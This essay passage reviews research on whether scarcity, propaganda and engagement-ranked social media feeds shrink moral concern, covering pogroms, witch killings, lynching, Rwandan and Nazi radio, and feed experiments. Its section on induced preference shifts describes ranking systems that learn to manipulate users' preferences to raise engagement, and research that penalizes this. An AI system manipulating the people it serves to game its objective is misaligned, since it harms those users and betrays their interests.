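Anderson, Johnson and Koyama, in *Jewish Persecutions and Weather Shocks*, studied 936 European cities that had Jewish communities at some point between 1100 and 1800. They counted 1,366 persecutions, of which 821 were expulsions and the rest violent attacks. They compared the dates with April to September temperatures, which climate scientists have reconstructed from tree rings, ice cores, pollen and written records. Cold growing seasons damaged wheat, and hatred of Jews could not have affected the temperature,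 so reverse causation is unlikely.

In a typical five-year period, a Jewish community had about a 2% chance of being persecuted. The chance rose to between 3% and 3.5% if the growing seasons of the previous five years had been about a third of a degree Celsius colder than usual. Much of this increase comes from the expulsions from Spain in 1492 and Portugal in 1497, and without them the chance rises only to about 2.5%. The link is also less certain in analyses of single years. But later temperatures did not predict earlier persecutions, so the result is less likely to be a statistical accident.

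The effect of cold was roughly twice as strong in regions with weak states, and it disappeared after about 1600. Anderson and colleagues explain this by rulers' financial motive for protecting Jews. Many Jews worked as moneylenders, and kings taxed them heavily, so a king lost revenue if a mob drove them out. France readmitted its Jews in 1315 on the condition that they lend money and serve the crown's finances. Terrible harvests followed, and in 1320 a peasant movement known as the Shepherds' Crusade attacked royal castles and then Jewish communities across the south. The king protected Jews where he could, but his authority didn't reach everywhere.

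A king who guards people for their taxes isn't showing them much moral concern, so he may have had little concern to lose when the harvest failed. The peasants may also have hated Jews just as much in good years. Anderson and colleagues don't try to explain that hatred, which had religious sources, such as the myth that Jews murdered Christian children. The protection Jews received clearly contracted in the cold years. The effect faded after 1600, which is consistent with Sauer's view that institutions can shield outsiders from the public's feelings, although better food markets and the movement of many Jews to eastern Europe may also have contributed.

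### Killing grandmothers in Tanzania

Scarcity can also turn people against their own families. The economist Edward Miguel's *Poverty and Witch Killing* (2005) uses records from 67 villages in a poor district of western Tanzania, where villagers killed 65 people as witches from 1992 to 2002. Nearly all the victims were women, their average age was about 58, and relatives typically did the killing.

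Murders of suspected witches were twice as common in years of drought or flood as in other years. Droughts and floods also reduced average income by about a quarter. Other murders didn't increase, which suggests that law and order hadn't simply broken down. But when Miguel allows for events that affected the whole district in a given year, the estimated effect falls by a third, and chance could produce one that large about one time in seven.

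Miguel thinks that poor families were killing members who cost more than they brought in. He doubts that they were looking for someone to blame for the weather, because epidemics of diseases such as cholera and measles didn't lead to more killings, even though 95% of people in a later survey said that villagers attacked witches for causing a death. Only 5% mentioned drought. He also notes that witch killings in one South African province fell sharply after the government introduced old-age pensions, though much else was changing there at the time.

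But the murders weren't simply a choice about who should eat, because even the poorest households could afford maize, and many of the murders took place in June and July, when food from the new harvest was arriving. Beliefs also seem to have mattered, since the extra murders in bad years occurred mostly in villages where traditional religion was strong. The areas where the region's main ethnic group lives have 12% of Tanzania's population but two-thirds of its reported witch killings, though other parts of the country are also poor and suffer droughts. Miguel suggests that the killings may require both a loss of income and a strong belief in witchcraft.

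The victims were mothers and grandmothers, whom most people would place at the centre of their moral circle, and a belief about witches gave their families a way to treat them as enemies. The picture of a circle that shrinks from the outside inwards therefore doesn't fit this case, and a survey of how villagers felt about foreigners would have missed this loss of concern for relatives.

### Cotton prices and lynching

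For decades, the standard evidence that hard times increase racial violence came from the American South. In 1940 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Robert Sears compared the number of Black people lynched each year from 1882 to 1930 with cotton prices and the state of the economy. They found more lynchings in bad years and argued that frustrated people attack a vulnerable target even when it has done nothing to cause their problems.

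In *From Lynching to Gay Bashing* (1998), Green, Glaser and Rich reanalysed the data, starting from a statistical model that seemed to confirm the finding. The table shows how changes in lynching correlated with three economic measures, with long-term trends removed where necessary. A negative number means more lynchings when the economy was worse.

| Economic measure | 1882–1920 | 1882–1930 | 1882–1938 |
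|---|---|---|---|
| Ayres index of national economic activity | −.22 | −.42 | −.13 |
| Value of cotton per acre | .09 | −.20 | .04 |
| Growth in national output per person | −.04 | −.17 | .06 |

The only strong correlation between economic conditions and lynchings depends on using the Ayres index and stopping in 1930, just as the Great Depression began. Output per person fell by 8.5% between 1930 and 1931, and lynchings fell from 20 to 12. The next year output fell by another 15.4%, and lynchings fell to 6. Green and colleagues also compared monthly unemployment in New York City from 1987 to 1995 with hate crimes against gay, Jewish, Black, white and Asian victims. Unemployment ranged from 4.3% to 13%, but they found no consistent link with hate crimes against any of the five groups.

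Green and colleagues suspect that frustration fades too fast to explain organised violence. In one early experiment, rats given an electric shock were more aggressive towards a target two seconds later, but not six seconds later, and a lynch mob takes longer than that to gather. They think that economic trouble leads to racial violence mainly when leaders sustain the anger and direct it at somebody. Before the East St. Louis riots of 1917, for example, propaganda portrayed Black workers as a threat to white workers' jobs. Officials who defended lynching, by contrast, usually accused Black people of immorality rather than of causing poverty.

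A national average can hide what happened locally, though. In *Saving lives one bale at a time*, Lombardi and Mriziq (2022) divided the cotton states into 67 weather regions and used 199 observations from the early twentieth century, 56 of which included a lynching. Heavy May rain damages cotton, and each inch above a region's average raised the chance of a lynching there by roughly five to seven percentage points over the year starting that August.

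Yet cotton yields showed no clear link with lynching. Lombardi and Mriziq argue that other factors affected both yields and violence, so they look only at the differences in yield that rain caused. This method is common in economics, but it works only if rain in May influenced lynching solely through cotton. The link was clear in the regions that grew a lot of cotton and absent in the rest, which supports their explanation, although there were only 49 observations from the rest. In more recent data on US states, from 2002 to 2008, *Hate Groups and Hate Crime* reports only weak evidence that economic hardship is related to hate crime.

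So local hardship may have made lynching more likely, but the old claim that it rose and fell with the national economy looks wrong. Even a solid link wouldn't necessarily mean that white southerners cared less about their Black neighbours in wet years, since many cared very little about them even in dry years.

### Scarcity in the laboratory

Experiments can change how scarce something seems without changing the real amount. The psychologists Amy Krosch and David Amodio did this in *Economic Scarcity Alters the Perception of Race* (2014). They flashed words about scarcity to some participants, too briefly to read consciously, and then showed participants computer-made faces that blended Black and white features. Those who had seen the scarcity words needed fewer Black features before they called a face Black.

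In another experiment, everyone had $10 to give away, but some participants believed they could have received $100. The researchers then worked out how each group pictured a Black face by asking participants to choose repeatedly between blurred images. The group who felt short of money pictured darker, more stereotypical faces. Other people, who knew nothing about the experiment, then divided money between recipients with the two groups' faces and gave less to those with faces from the scarcity group.

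These experiments are close to a test of felt scarcity on its own, since both groups really had $10. But they had only dozens of participants, and experiments that rely on subliminal words have often failed to replicate. Other studies offer some support. Crimston and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by other researchers in which thinking about scarcity also made people more inclined to classify mixed-race faces as Black. Krosch and Amodio reported in 2019 that scarcity slowed white participants' brain responses to Black faces, and that the delay was associated with giving Black recipients less. The findings still need a large replication by an independent team that publishes its plans in advance.

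The measure is also only indirectly related to moral concern. Calling a face Black isn't hostile in itself, and it would lead to less concern only in someone who already valued Black people less. The amounts of money people gave are better evidence, but the people who gave less weren't the ones who felt short of money.

Competition may matter more than shortage itself. Crimston and colleagues report that people are more likely to deny a being moral standing when its needs conflict with their own, as when an animal's habitat is on valuable land. Such a conflict can arise even when the people who want the land aren't poor.

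### Trust and inequality in 36 countries

In *Moral Expansiveness Around the World* (2022), Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues gave the 30-entity scale to 6,665 people, mostly students, at 41 universities in 36 countries. The average score was 46 out of 90, close to the American average from the earlier study. Only about 4% of the variation in scores was between countries, so where someone lives is a weak predictor of the size of their moral circle.

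Within countries, people who trusted others less tended to have smaller moral circles, and so did people who thought their society was losing its shared moral standards. The differences were small. People one standard deviation more trusting than their compatriots scored about 0.9 points higher, and people who perceived the gap between the richest and the poorest as one standard deviation wider scored about 0.5 points lower. Distrust of political leaders made no clear difference.

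Actual conditions predicted scores even less well. National income per person, general prosperity and the murder rate, like the Gini coefficient, had no clear link with scores once the researchers controlled for the other factors. People who placed themselves lower on the social ladder didn't have clearly smaller circles either. These results are some evidence against the idea that concern widens as people get richer, but university students are a poor sample for testing it because the poorest people in a country rarely get to university.

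Kirkland and colleagues propose that inequality erodes trust and that low trust then narrows concern. But they questioned each person only once, so they can't tell which came first. People who care about strangers may find it easier to trust them. The researchers controlled for age, gender, politics and social status, but another trait, such as a gloomy temperament, could still produce the whole pattern. A gloomy person might distrust strangers, see a huge gap between rich and poor, and feel little concern for people she expects to cheat her. A better test would change what some people believe about inequality, or follow the same people for years to see whether trust falls before concern does.

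Stéphane Côté and two colleagues tried something like the first test in 2015. They led some Americans to believe that their home state was very unequal, and the richer people in that group gave away less than the poorer ones. They found the same pattern in a national survey. But in 2019 Stefan Schmukle and colleagues looked for it in three large data sets, including one from 30 countries, and didn't find it.

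Christian Elbæk and colleagues (2023) analysed a larger survey of about 50,000 people in 67 countries. People who ranked themselves lower in society actually reported larger moral circles, as did people in countries with more income inequality. Both surveys rely on self-reports, but together they give little reason to think that poverty or inequality reliably narrows concern.

### Sharing when there is little to share

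Disasters create sudden, severe shortages, and people often respond by sharing. Sociologists such as Enrico Quarantelli, who spent decades studying floods, earthquakes and explosions, found that survivors usually rescued and fed one another, and that panic and looting were much rarer than officials expected. After the 2008 earthquake in Sichuan, China, researchers asked children to share a reward with another child. Nine-year-olds shared more than children of the same age had before the earthquake, while six-year-olds shared less. Three years later, sharing in both age groups had returned to its earlier level.

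Much of this kindness goes to neighbours and fellow survivors, so it resembles wartime solidarity. When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, volunteers took their own boats into the city to rescue strangers. But police from the suburb of Gretna blocked a bridge to people, most of them Black, who were trying to walk out of the city. The police said they feared looting and disorder, and the news was full of exaggerated reports of violence.

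Poorer people aren't much less generous than richer people in ordinary times. In *Social Class and Prosociality* (2025), Junhui Wu and colleagues combined studies of more than two million people and found that those of higher social class were slightly more inclined to help, with a correlation below .1. Since richer people have more to give, this small difference is little evidence that being poor makes people care less. But these studies mostly compare people who have long been richer or poorer, and a family that suddenly loses its harvest may react differently.

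The best-known case of scarcity destroying concern is the Ik, a small group of farmers in the mountains of north-eastern Uganda. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull lived with them during a famine in the mid-1960s. In *The Mountain People* (1972) he described adults taking food from the mouths of the old, and parents turning children out at about three to look after themselves. He came to dislike the Ik so much that he recommended breaking up their society and scattering its members.

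The linguist Bernd Heine, who worked with the Ik in the 1980s, found that Turnbull had misunderstood a good deal and that some of his main informants weren't Ik. Cathryn Townsend and colleagues, who later lived among the Ik, report in *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda* (2020) that the Ik gave away about as much in an experimental game as people elsewhere. They gave more when the researchers reminded them of their traditions, which include a duty to share with people in need and a belief that spirits punish selfishness.

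Townsend and colleagues allow that Turnbull may really have seen what he described. They think sharing collapsed because there was almost nothing to share, and came back when there was food. If so, the famine mostly left people unable to help. Concern may have contracted as well, since taking food from an old man's mouth goes further than failing to feed him, but the norm of sharing survived. This counts a little against premise 4, because it suggests that even an extreme narrowing can reverse when conditions improve.

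### Whether believing in scarcity is enough

Real scarcity seems to narrow concern most dangerously when people already believe a story that makes someone a target and nobody is willing or able to protect that person. Such stories included medieval peasants' myths about Jews and Tanzanian families' beliefs about witches. The Tanzanian government did little to stop the killings of accused witches. Courts convicted only seven of the 1,622 people arrested in connection with those killings during the 1970s and 1980s.

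The evidence for an effect of felt scarcity alone is much weaker. Felt scarcity may have changed how Krosch and Amodio's participants pictured a face, but nobody has shown that it's enough to make people attack their neighbours. Blaming someone for people's poverty is probably more dangerous than just telling them they are poor, and such blame can work on people who have good reason to feel desperate. This supports premise 2, but it also means the same message may do much more harm in a bad year than in a good one.

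In September 1923, an earthquake destroyed much of Tokyo and Yokohama and left Japanese and Korean residents equally short of food and shelter. False rumours spread that Koreans were poisoning wells and setting fires, and some police and officials passed them on. Over the next few days, mobs, soldiers and police killed thousands of Koreans.

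## Propaganda before AI

Nobody can say how many of the Koreans killed after the Tokyo earthquake would have lived if the rumours had never spread, because the killers had also just lost their homes, and some may have despised Koreans for years. Most claims about the power of propaganda face the same difficulty in separating its effect from other causes. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) quotes Hitler's propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, who called radio "the most important instrument of mass influence that exists anywhere". But Goebbels was not a neutral judge, and the Nazis were also using laws, schools and violence.

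To isolate the effect of a message, researchers compare places that were much alike except that only some could receive it. Radio suits this method because reception depends on hills and distance, which usually have nothing to do with what people think of their neighbours. Economists have since used similar methods to study social media and hate crime.

### The persuasion rate

Studies measure different outcomes, such as votes or donations, so researchers need a common measure of how well a message worked. The persuasion rate is the share of people who changed their behaviour because of a message, among those who received it and weren't already doing what it encouraged. To estimate it, researchers take the difference in behaviour between more and less exposed areas, divide it by the difference in exposure, and divide the result by the share of people who weren't already doing what the message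 encouraged.

Suppose a radio station urges people to support an extremist party. In one district, 60% of adults listen and 12% support the party. In a similar district, 20% listen and 10% support it. Without the broadcasts, 9% would have supported it in both. The additional 40 percentage points of listeners raised support by 2 points, so the station won over 5% of its listeners (2 divided by 40). But 9% of listeners would have supported the party anyway, so the station persuaded about 5.5% of the listeners it could have persuaded (5% divided by 0.91), or roughly one in eighteen.

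The size of the audience matters as much as the rate. This station would raise the party's support by five points if everybody in the country listened, and by half a point if a tenth did. The rate also doesn't measure how long people stay persuaded or how far their views move, both of which matter for premise 4.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

In April 1994 extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority took over the government and began to exterminate the Tutsi minority, about a tenth of the population. By late July they had killed at least 500,000 Tutsis. Members of the extremist movement had set up a radio station, RTLM, in 1993. It accused Tutsis of conspiring to seize power and told Hutus to kill them in self-defence.

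RTLM had two transmitters, and Rwanda is so hilly that a ridge could block the signal to one village but not to its neighbour. Yanagizawa-Drott calculated the signal in 1,065 villages and compared villages within the same small administrative area, allowing for their altitude and distance from the transmitter. He measured participation in the killing by the number of people local courts later prosecuted. Nationwide, these courts prosecuted about 77,000 people for organised violence, mostly by militias, and 433,000 for individual violence.

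Villages with full RTLM reception had 62 to 69% more people prosecuted than villages with none. Reception of Radio Rwanda, the less extreme government station, made no clear difference, which suggests that RTLM's content mattered, rather than radio access in general. Militia violence was also higher where people in other villages within ten kilometres could hear RTLM. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that the station caused about 51,000 people to take part, 10% of all participants. It accounts for an estimated 29% of participation in militia violence, mostly through its effect on neighbouring villages. The estimate of this neighbour effect is imprecise, and the true effect could plausibly be only a quarter as large.

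The study's biggest weakness is that nobody recorded who listened to RTLM. A signal map shows where people could have heard it, and on average only about a third of households owned a radio. Without listening figures, nobody can calculate a persuasion rate. If Rwandans in villages with good reception didn't listen much more than other Rwandans, something else must explain the extra violence.

The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed more than 200 perpetrators, and most told him that radio wasn't the main reason they had joined in. They had an incentive to blame the radio, so their denials deserve some weight. They said local leaders and "young toughs" had gone through their communities recruiting men face to face. Straus concluded that RTLM spurred on some hardliners and reinforced what local leaders were already saying. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide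 II* finds it plausible that, as Straus argues, the broadcasts mattered only "when situated in a broader context of violence". It points out that Yanagizawa-Drott's method can't disprove this, because all the villages he compared were in the middle of the same genocide.

The two accounts can both be true. If radio won over a few militia leaders, who then recruited men from the surrounding hills, most of those men could truthfully say that someone other than RTLM had persuaded them.

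How much of this was a loss of moral concern is less clear. RTLM also let listeners know that the government wouldn't punish them for killing Tutsis or taking their property, and that Hutus who refused to join in would count as accomplices of the enemy. Militias and soldiers did kill thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide. One killer recalled that the work was "more productive than raising crops", because he could loot sheet metal from his victims' houses. So people might have joined in out of hatred, greed or fear. Whatever their motives, RTLM announced that the norms protecting Tutsis no longer applied, and its listeners seem to have believed it.

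### Serbian radio in Croatia

Croatia and Serbia fought a war from 1991 to 1995. More than a decade later, Serbian public radio was still nationalistic, and some Croatian villages near the border could pick it up. Serbian and Croatian are about as close as British and American English, and some Croats apparently tuned in to hear old Yugoslav singers.

For *Cross-border Media and Nationalism*, DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues (2012) tested reception with an ordinary radio in 139 of these villages and picked up Serbian stations in 16. In those 16 villages, extreme Croatian nationalist parties received 2.3 percentage points more of the vote in 2007 than the roughly 5.7% they would have received without Serbian radio. Graffiti insulting Serbs was about twice as common there as in villages without reception. Reception of Hungarian radio, which few Croats can understand, had no effect on votes.

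In a street survey of 70 people in nine villages, the share who listened to Serbian radio was 31 percentage points higher in villages that could receive it. Because only 56% of registered voters had turned out, the researchers converted the extra votes into a share of everyone who could have voted before calculating the persuasion rate. The rate was 4.3% when they tested reception with a radio and 2.7% when they used the calculated signal strength. Both figures are rough because the survey was so small.

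The broadcasts were made for people in Serbia and presumably weren't meant to win votes for Croatian nationalists, so "persuasion" doesn't describe their effect well. DellaVigna and colleagues think the programmes reminded Croats that some Serbs were still hostile to them. They played about 15 minutes of radio to 80 Croatian students in three groups. Students who heard nationalist Serbian public radio felt colder towards Serbs afterwards, and were less willing to work with one, than those who heard only Croatian stations. Their attitudes to Bosnians and Hungarians didn't change. A more neutral Serbian station generally had a weaker effect. The experiment may overstate the effect of ordinary listening, because the public radio recording included a song about a Serbian commander accused of war crimes in Croatia, and the students filled in the questionnaire straight afterwards.

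This is evidence for premise 2, and it fits Buchanan and Powell's theory, in which signs of an outgroup's hostility reduce concern for it. The evidence also shows that a broadcaster can turn people against an outgroup without trying to.

### The same radio network under two governments

Germany's radio network served opposite causes within a few weeks. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared areas with stronger and weaker signals. Before 1933, the democratic government controlled political broadcasting and used it to air pro-government news, and support for the Nazis grew more slowly in areas with access to radio.

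Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, took control of radio, and held the last competitive election on 5 March. Five weeks of Nazi broadcasts reversed the earlier effect. Radio then helped the party enrol new members. Once the dictatorship was secure, radio also led more ordinary Germans to attack Jews or denounce them to the authorities.

But this last effect depended on where people lived. The broadcasts worked best in places with a long history of antisemitism, which the researchers judged from evidence such as medieval pogroms. Where antisemitism had historically been weak, the broadcasts backfired, and access to radio was associated with fewer hostile acts against Jews. Perhaps listeners who thought well of their Jewish neighbours concluded that the regime was lying to them. The national average therefore understates the broadcasts' effect in places with a long history of antisemitism.

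The period before 1933 gives some reason to doubt premise 5, since government broadcasts held the Nazis back, though only while that government lasted.

### Germans who went to school under the Nazis

The radio studies cover events within months or a few years of the broadcasts. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) examined how Germans felt about Jews half a century after the regime fell. They used national surveys from 1996 and 2006 with questions such as whether Jews exploit their status as victims for financial gain, an example they give in *Taught to hate*.

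Germans who had grown up under the Nazis were much more antisemitic than those born earlier or later. They were two to three times as likely as the population overall to give extreme answers to a series of questions. Old age can't easily explain this, because people who were even older, and had left school before 1933, had milder views. However, few people in this older group were still alive to answer, and those who grew up under the Nazis had also lived through bombing and defeat at an impressionable age.

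Indoctrination is a more convincing explanation than the war because antisemitic attitudes increased most among people born in districts that had supported antisemitic parties before 1914. There is no obvious reason why air raids would have produced that pattern. Voigtländer and Voth think schooling probably had more effect than radio or cinema. Children could switch off a broadcast, but they had to attend lessons, where Nazi teachers could repeat the same message for years.

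The older hostility also lasted. *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012) finds that votes for antisemitic parties between 1890 and 1933 still strongly predicted local attitudes to Jews in the same recent surveys, partly because parents passed their views on to their children.

This is the best evidence so far for premise 4. These Germans had spent fifty years hearing that what they learned at school was false and had led to mass murder, yet they were still much more likely than other Germans to believe it. The evidence supports premise 5 less well, because Germans who started school after the war were much less antisemitic. Opposing messages didn't fully undo the effects of Nazi teaching on those who received it, but those messages, or at least the end of that teaching, seem to have kept most of the next generation from adopting the same beliefs.

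### When people start saying what they already think

Propaganda can also narrow concern without changing anybody's private opinion. Imagine a town where 400 of 1,000 adults would like to keep refugees out, but each believes only a few dozen others agree. They say nothing because they expect their neighbours to be appalled. Then a referendum shows that 400 people voted to close the local shelter. Nobody has changed their mind, but the next morning a refugee may hear insults that nobody would have dared to shout the day before.

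Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin tested this idea before and after the 2016 US presidential election, in *From Extreme to Mainstream* (2020). They recruited people online in states that Donald Trump was almost certain to win, and offered them a little money if they authorised a donation to an anti-immigration organisation. Before the election, 54% agreed when their choice was anonymous, but only 34% did when they thought a researcher might find out. This gap disappeared among participants who had first read that Trump was certain to win their state. After his victory, it also disappeared among those who had not read this.

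Participants became more willing to support the organisation openly, but anonymous support did not rise. So Trump's victory seems to have changed what they thought others would tolerate, while leaving their own views of immigration much the same. In a second experiment, people punished someone less for publicly expressing a xenophobic view if he came from a place where the view was popular.

This kind of change can be very fast, because a norm of silence depends on what people expect each other to think, and one well-publicised result can change all of those expectations at once. To change people's private views, a propagandist has to persuade each person separately, and the low persuasion rates show that most will resist. But another result could restore the silence just as quickly, which counts against premise 4.

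A weakening of protective norms is still contraction, and it may also change what people actually feel. If children partly learn whom to care about from what adults say, as Marshall and colleagues suggest, a child who grows up hearing open contempt may come to feel it.

### What propaganda needed

The largest effects came where one side controlled what people heard. In Rwanda, RTLM's effect on violence was about half as strong where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary schooling was six percentage points higher, even though Rwandan schools had taught ethnic stereotypes. Yanagizawa-Drott suggests that people who could read had access to Rwanda's independent newspapers, of which there were at least 30. Serbian radio, by contrast, competed with Croatian stations that everyone in the street survey could receive, and it persuaded only a few per cent of its listeners.

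Propaganda also needed some existing hostility to be effective. The German results show this most clearly. But more hostility didn't always make propaganda more effective. Serbian radio seems to have had less effect in the Croatian villages where more people had been disabled in the war, probably because nationalism was already strong there.

A state could turn hostility into violence by protecting those who acted on it. RTLM could promise its listeners that they would not be punished for murder, because it spoke for the people who would otherwise have arrested them. Serbian radio had no power over Croatia's police, and the harm that DellaVigna and colleagues measured there consisted of votes and graffiti. To produce a change that lasted fifty years, the Nazis also needed to school children for up to twelve years.

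Few governments have had all of these advantages at once, so the record gives limited support to premise 4 when a message has to compete with others in a free country. The main exception is the change in norms around Trump's election, which took a single night and no monopoly, but did require people who already held the views.

Rwanda's propagandists were also vulnerable because they depended on one station. During the genocide Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers, asked other countries to jam RTLM. The US Department of Defense estimated the cost at about $4 million, and State Department officials decided against it, partly out of respect for free speech and Rwanda's sovereignty. RTLM stayed on the air until Tutsi-led rebels took power in July.

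## Feeds optimized for engagement

The people who ran RTLM meant to turn Hutus against Tutsis, whereas the engineers who build social media feeds mostly want people to keep scrolling, because platforms earn money by showing advertisements. If feeds narrow moral concern, they probably do it as a side effect, which is the sense of "optimization" in premise 3.

### How a feed ranks posts

A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Most large platforms now optimize for engagement instead, choosing posts by their predicted effect on clicks, replies, viewing time or return visits. When a user opens the app, the system gathers recent posts, some from accounts she follows and some from strangers. A model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely she is to respond to each post in various ways. According to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification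 of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), Twitter (now X) was predicting ten kinds of response in April 2023, including reposting, replying and lingering on a post for at least two minutes. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results for each post and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. It then uses what she does next as data for later predictions.

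Twitter published its weights that spring. A like was worth 0.5 points, a reply 13.5, and a report to the moderators −369. Suppose the model gives Ruth, the invented survey respondent, a 10% chance of liking a photo of a neighbour's dog and a 1% chance of replying to it. The photo scores 0.185. An insult aimed at the other party has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, perhaps an angry one, so it scores 0.425 and ranks above the photo. If there is also a 0.1% chance that Ruth will report the insult, its score falls to 0.056 and it ranks below the photo.

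A feed can promote or demote hostile posts, depending on how people respond and how engineers weight those responses. From 2017, Facebook gave an "angry" reaction five times the weight of a like, according to internal documents that The Washington Post reported in 2021. When the company cut that weight to zero in 2020, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active as before.

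Hostile posts tend to get a response. In 2021, Steve Rathje and two colleagues analysed 2.7 million posts by US news outlets and members of Congress, and found that each additional word referring to the opposing party raised the odds of someone sharing a post by 67%. But this doesn't show how much the feed's ranking adds to the effect, since people who enjoy such posts may choose to follow the accounts that write them.

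### When changing the user pays

A ranking system can also increase engagement by changing what its users respond to. When a system built to satisfy users' wants changes those wants, the change is called an induced preference shift.

Suppose users click on 5% of the ordinary posts they see. At first they click on 4% of hostile posts, but each hostile post a user sees makes her 0.2 percentage points more likely to click on the next one. The table shows how many clicks a platform can expect from 1,000 such users if it shows them only one kind of post.

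| Posts each user sees | Clicks if all are ordinary | Clicks if all are hostile | Chance of a click on the last hostile post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 4.0% |
| 6 | 300 | 270 | 5.0% |
| 11 | 550 | 550 | 6.0% |
| 12 | 600 | 612 | 6.2% |
| 30 | 1,500 | 2,070 | 9.8% |

For every 100 users, *n* ordinary posts get 5*n* clicks and *n* hostile posts get 4*n* + 0.1*n*(*n* − 1), so the hostile posts get more clicks in total when *n* is more than 11. A ranker that optimizes only for the next click never shows a hostile post, because the first one would have a click rate of 4%, compared with 5% for an ordinary post. A ranker that plans over more than 11 posts gets the most clicks by showing only hostile ones, because each raises the click rate of those after it. The ranker only has to learn, from data on past users, that people who saw more of these posts went on to click more. It needs no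 concept of hostility, and nobody has to program it to make users hostile. By the thirtieth hostile post, the click rate is 9.8%, which could be mistaken for proof that users are getting what they want.

The short-sighted ranker will also start showing Ruth hostile posts if she has already seen six on another site, because her chance of clicking on the next one is then 5.2%. But the planner might gain nothing from showing them if her new taste wore off overnight, or if hostile posts drove enough people off the platform.

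Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) produced this effect in an early simulation, described in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They trained one ranker to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise engagement over time. Both used reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and error and which YouTube and Meta had also explored for recommendations. The simulated users chose more predictably when they held certain preferences, which made them easier to please. The long-term ranker moved most users towards one such set of preferences and got 31% more engagement than the short-term ranker. The short-term ranker pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly. However, the long-term ranker's choices had slightly negative value when judged by the users' original preferences.

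Carroll and colleagues then penalised the long-term ranker for moving users away from their original preferences, and from the preferences they would have developed if they had seen posts at random. It got about 30% less engagement but scored far better when judged by users' original preferences. The simulation shows that the incentive to change users can exist and that designers can counter it. It provides little evidence of how often real systems act on that incentive, because the researchers chose a setting in which manipulation would increase engagement. None of the experiments on real feeds tests whether a ranker has learned to change its users.

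### What engagement ranking amplifies

Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 to find out what Twitter's ranking algorithm adds to users' own choices about whom to follow. For each person, they collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the posts in a mixed order.

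Posts the algorithm picked expressed more hostility towards a political outgroup (by 0.24 SD) and more anger (by 0.47 SD, or 0.75 SD among political posts alone) than posts in the chronological feed. After reading the algorithm's political posts, people felt worse about the other party (by 0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own. They said they wanted these posts less than the chronological feed's political posts, though they slightly preferred the algorithm's posts overall.

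One possible remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want to see. Milli and colleagues tried this with about 20 posts per person. The resulting feed contained less anger and hostility, but nearly all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The feed's effect on how readers felt about the other party was not clearly different from that of the engagement-based feed. People seem to choose some of this contempt deliberately, though with only about 20 posts to choose from, they may have had few civil ones from the other side.

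This is good evidence that engagement ranking shows people more hostile messages than their choice of accounts alone would, which supports half of premise 3. The evidence that those messages narrow moral concern is weaker, because participants gave their ratings right after each post, and a feeling such as irritation with Republicans may fade within hours.

### Experiments that change the feed

Later experiments changed what people saw for days or months and then asked about their feelings. Most measured affective polarization, which is dislike of people in the opposing political party rather than disagreement with their policies.

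Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran a ten-day experiment on X during the 2024 US election campaign (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025). A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to working with the other party. The model flagged posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes, about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

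After three days with normal feeds, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed for some participants and added extra ones for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds. In total, 1,256 people finished. On a scale from 0 to 100, those who saw fewer flagged posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. Both estimates are imprecise, and the true effects could be close to zero or about twice as large as estimated. Most participants hadn't noticed any change in their feeds, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

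Surveys inside the feed found that the extra posts also made people angrier and sadder, but a survey the day after the experiment found no clear difference in emotions. People were still colder towards the other party that day, but nobody checked whether they still were a month later.

Posts flagged as hostile didn't draw more engagement than other political posts, but political posts drew more than non-political ones. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that feeds probably amplify hostile posts anyway, because feeds amplify politics and a third of the political posts were hostile.

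Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and much longer test. Over six months around the same election, they changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American volunteers, again through a browser extension. Their sample of 9,386 people included a control group and five groups, each with a different ranker. Two of the rankers moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and one of those also moved down insults and moral outrage. A third replaced some political posts with posts that defied stereotypes, such as a Democrat rejecting reparations for slavery. A fourth picked out political posts that a language model predicted would appeal to both parties, and the fifth added news from 95 reliable outlets.

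Across the five rankers, affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees from an average of about 40, but this change isn't statistically significant by the usual standard. The news ranker and the one that demoted outrage had the clearest effects, at 0.044 and 0.042 SD.

These effects are tiny. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's summary for general readers, compares them with the long-run rise in American polarization. That rise has averaged about 0.6 degrees a year, so 1.5 degrees undoes two and a half years of it. The team also expects a platform could achieve more, because the extension didn't work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and because politicians and journalists might write differently if calmer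 posts reached more people. This is plausible, but the experiment couldn't test it. If the team is right, ordinary engagement ranking may also do more harm than experiments on scattered individuals can detect.

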